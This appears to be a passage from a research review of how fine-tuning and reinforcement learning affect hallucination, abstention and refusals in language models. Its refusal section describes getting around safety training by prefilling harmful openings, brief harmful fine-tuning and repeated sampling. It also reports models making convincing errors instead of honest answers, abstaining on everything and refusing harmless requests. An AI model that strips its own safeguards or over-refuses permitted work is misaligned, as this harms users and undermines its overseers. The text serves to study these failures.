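Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer another explanation. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by no more than four with the codes. If the harm came from learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds of name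 should have caused it equally.

Two mixed conditions, in which random pieces replaced part of each name, fell in between. With 10,000 facts, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, increasing with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented names and those of real cities. This is the carry-over between similar prompts described earlier. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece.

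The remedy, self-distillation, again uses no negative answers. The researchers save a copy of the model after one pass over known facts, then add a term to the SFT loss that penalises the KL divergence between the copy's predictions and those of the model in training. Standard SFT lowered accuracy on facts outside the training data by about 15 points from its peak. Self-distillation lowered it by only about two, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, the drops were 7.4 points with standard SFT and 1.7 with self-distillation.

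Kaplan and colleagues say their results are hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural account, but they count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Their experiments don't measure how often a model makes up answers to questions it could never answer, which Kang and colleagues tested. Both explanations can be right, for different errors. A penalty for wrong answers could discourage guessing, but preserving a model's existing knowledge mainly requires limiting how much training changes the model.

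### Rewards that make abstaining worthwhile

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to abstain only if abstaining scores better than a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained. Wrong answers scored −3 in both cases, so the penalty alone did not teach the model to abstain.

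The rewards determine how confident a model should be before it answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect $p - \lambda(1 - p)$ points from answering, so it should answer only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

The threshold is 50% with $\lambda = 1$ and 99% with $\lambda = 100$, the paper's suggested value for medical diagnosis. With $\lambda = 0$, a wrong answer has no penalty, so the model should always answer. Standard training on problems with checkable answers uses $\lambda = 0$, so it too rewards guessing.

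*TruthRL* (2025) uses $\lambda = 1$ with GRPO. The table shows how far the reward for each kind of answer is above or below its group's average in two groups of eight, before any rescaling.

| Group of eight answers | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 2 abstentions, 5 wrong | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 right, 2 abstentions, 1 wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and less likely to abstain on those it usually gets right. Developers don't have to label which facts the model knows, because its own right and wrong answers provide that information. This is an advantage over SFT, which needs separate testing to find which questions the model should be trained to answer with "I don't know". But the model must sometimes write "I don't know" before a reward can reinforce it, so Goldberg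 suggests starting with SFT on some examples of abstaining.

The opposite risk is that a model becomes too cautious. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer can make a model abstain on everything. If all eight answers in a group are "I don't know", they all score 0, so none beats the average and learning stops. A model that often fails early in training may therefore stop attempting questions it could have learned to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the size of the reward for abstaining controls a trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

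Long answers are a further problem, because a program can't check a biography simply by comparing it with a known result. Developers instead use a reward model, which can itself be wrong about unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. When all the training answers about unfamiliar subjects were correct, the reward model generally rated answers about such subjects as correct, even false ones. Reinforcement learning can then make these overrated answers more likely. The researchers found that overestimates did more harm than underestimates, and that language models trained with reward models designed to avoid overestimates wrote more factual biographies and plot summaries.

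In his talk, Schulman raised the related problem that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which of two answers people prefer, but not how much more correct the preferred answer is. People may prefer whatever sounds right, so a negative signal from the reward model could teach a language model to make convincing errors instead of being honest.

### Refusals that depend on their first words

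Safety training by SFT pairs harmful requests only with refusals, so it gives a model no examples of how to continue once a harmful answer has begun.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acts mainly on the opening of an answer. They compared chat models from Meta and Google with the base models they came from, feeding both the same harmful answers token by token. The models' predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

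Starting a model's answer with a refusal is almost enough to make it safe, even without safety training. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training could lower its loss by making such openings more likely and changing little else.

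Chat models' predictions after the first few tokens of an answer remain much as they were after pretraining. When researchers began an answer with harmful text, the rate of harmful answers from the chat models they tested rose from near zero to more than half. Further fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed predictions of the first few tokens most, and six training steps raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

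Llama-2-7B-Chat had been through reinforcement learning as well as SFT, so negative feedback had not removed the weakness. Qi and colleagues explain that people rarely write a refusal that follows a harmful opening, so SFT has no such examples. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so training has almost none to penalise. Using a stored harmful answer as the rejected half of a preference pair would let training penalise the text that follows the opening. On-policy data may therefore be the wrong choice here, even though they help elsewhere.

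The fix is to train on answers that start badly and then turn into refusals. This often made models more robust to several kinds of attack. The model still learns by imitating target answers, and leaving the bad opening out of the loss avoids training the model to write it. But developers have to anticipate the kinds of bad start, just as the shop had to think of including a refund request on day 31.

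### Refusing harmless requests

Refusals can also carry over to harmless requests with similar wording. A model that learns to refuse "How do I blow up a house?" may refuse "How do I blow up a balloon?"

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of the problem to stock phrases in the target answers. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. Between runs they changed only the answers to the harmful requests, using a stock refusal, a reason for refusing, or both. The table gives the share of requests that two of the models answered. The harmless requests come from XSTest and are worded like harmful ones, and the harmful requests come from MaliciousInstruct.

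| Target answer to a harmful request | Llama, harmless | Llama, harmful | Mistral, harmless | Mistral, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 60% | 4% | 60% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Moving the stock phrase to the end made the Llama model answer 50% more harmless requests. This fits the finding about opening words. When every refusal starts the same way, the model can fit the first tokens by reacting to alarming words in the prompt. A reason such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" has to match the request, so when refusals open with a reason, distinguishing one request from another lowers the training loss more.

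Despite the improvement, both models answered slightly more of the harmful requests. But on four tests with prompts designed to get around safety training, the models trained only on reasons did about as well as those trained on the usual format.

None of these runs used a false refusal as a negative answer. Penalizing a refusal of the balloon question would directly mark where refusals should stop, but so would training on an answer that explains how to inflate a balloon. Few of the 1,024 ordinary instructions are likely to contain such misleading wording, so the training data contained little evidence of this boundary. For false refusals, as for the refund policy, better coverage by positive examples can achieve much of what people expect from negative ones.

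### Removing the worst answers

A model whose answers are good on average may still occasionally write a very bad one. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) credited reinforcement learning with removing such answers. It observed that human annotators vary in skill and that SFT learns from their poor answers as well as their good ones, and argued that a reward model quickly learns to give the poor ones low scores, even where annotators could not have written a better answer themselves. As training went on, scores rose overall and fewer answers scored very low.

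This fits the earlier calculation that rare bad answers barely raise the SFT loss but can receive a much lower reward. However, Meta measured the shift with reward-model scores, and training a model to raise such scores should increase them even if its answers improve less than its scores do.

The image experiments described earlier are newer and used a separate judge. On short captions, one form of DPO improved the worst answers more than SFT on corrected mistakes did, but on long captions the two methods scored almost the same.

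Rare failures are hard to measure with ordinary tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 330 test requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be almost 1%, even if those requests are typical of what users send. At a rate of 1%, someone who samples 100 answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful one. Qi and colleagues note that repeated sampling with varied settings produces harmful answers from safety-trained models, because a random draw can miss the opening words of refusal on which the rest of the answer depends.

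### What later stages add in current models

Researchers can use published checkpoints to see what a model gains after SFT. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 checkpoints taken after SFT, after preference optimisation and after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V4 merges separate specialists, so it has no SFT-only version to compare.

Becker and colleagues tested the three checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. They used the 500 biographies and WildHalu, a set of questions about 500 people, places and other subjects. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from their counts of supported claims and percentages.

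| Model | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | WildHalu declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 7 | 6,939 | 1,970 |
| After preference optimisation | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 25 | 7,566 | 2,310 |
| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 29 | 7,235 | 1,980 |
| Recall Rewrite, SFT only | 120 | 3,730 | 4,200 | 40 | 6,730 | 1,410 |

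The SFT checkpoint made more than twice as many unsupported claims as supported ones in its biographies. Later training stages cut the unsupported claims by 57% without reducing the supported ones. But on WildHalu, the final model made as many unsupported claims as the SFT checkpoint.

Most of the improvement from preference optimisation came from declining to answer. The SFT checkpoint and the next checkpoint both made about 21 unsupported claims per biography written, but the number of people the model declined to write about rose from nine to 200. Some of the preferred answers in Olmo 3's data come from a stronger model, so the change may be due as much to that model's tendency to decline as to any penalty on invented facts.

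The model in the last row gives some reason to doubt that honesty requires those stages. Becker and colleagues trained it from the same base with SFT alone, on far less data. It made the fewest unsupported claims on both tests, but it also made fewer supported claims than any official checkpoint. They did not test whether later stages would improve it.

### Whether a few good examples are enough

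The opposing view is that SFT needs only a few excellent answers. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Human judges rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and ability in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style to use.

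Several of the later results support this hypothesis. A few words of refusal made base models behave almost like safety-trained ones, and Kim and Kim made models refuse nearly all harmful requests with just 256 examples. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models mostly acquire facts in pretraining and learn to use them better in fine-tuning. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only a model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens, the model learned a question-answering task almost perfectly but learned almost none of the new facts.

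The same results also show the limits of a small dataset. If fine-tuning mainly changes style, it can make a model sound knowledgeable or safe when it is neither. LIMA had only 13 training examples related to safety, and it answered safely on six of ten test prompts with malicious intent. In the experiment by Kim and Kim, the 256 examples that taught the Llama model to refuse harmful requests also made it refuse most of the harmless requests that resembled them.

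More positive examples do not reliably fix this either. Becker and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen3-4B on their 3,468 conversations and, separately, on Tülu 3, a much larger dataset. The larger dataset raised the score for following checkable instructions from 57.5 to 71.7. But in biographies, the share of supported claims was 36.0% with the small dataset and 34.4% with the large one, and the model trained on the large one declined only one of the 500 biography requests. Rewriting the small dataset to fit what the model knew raised the share of supported claims to 56.2%.
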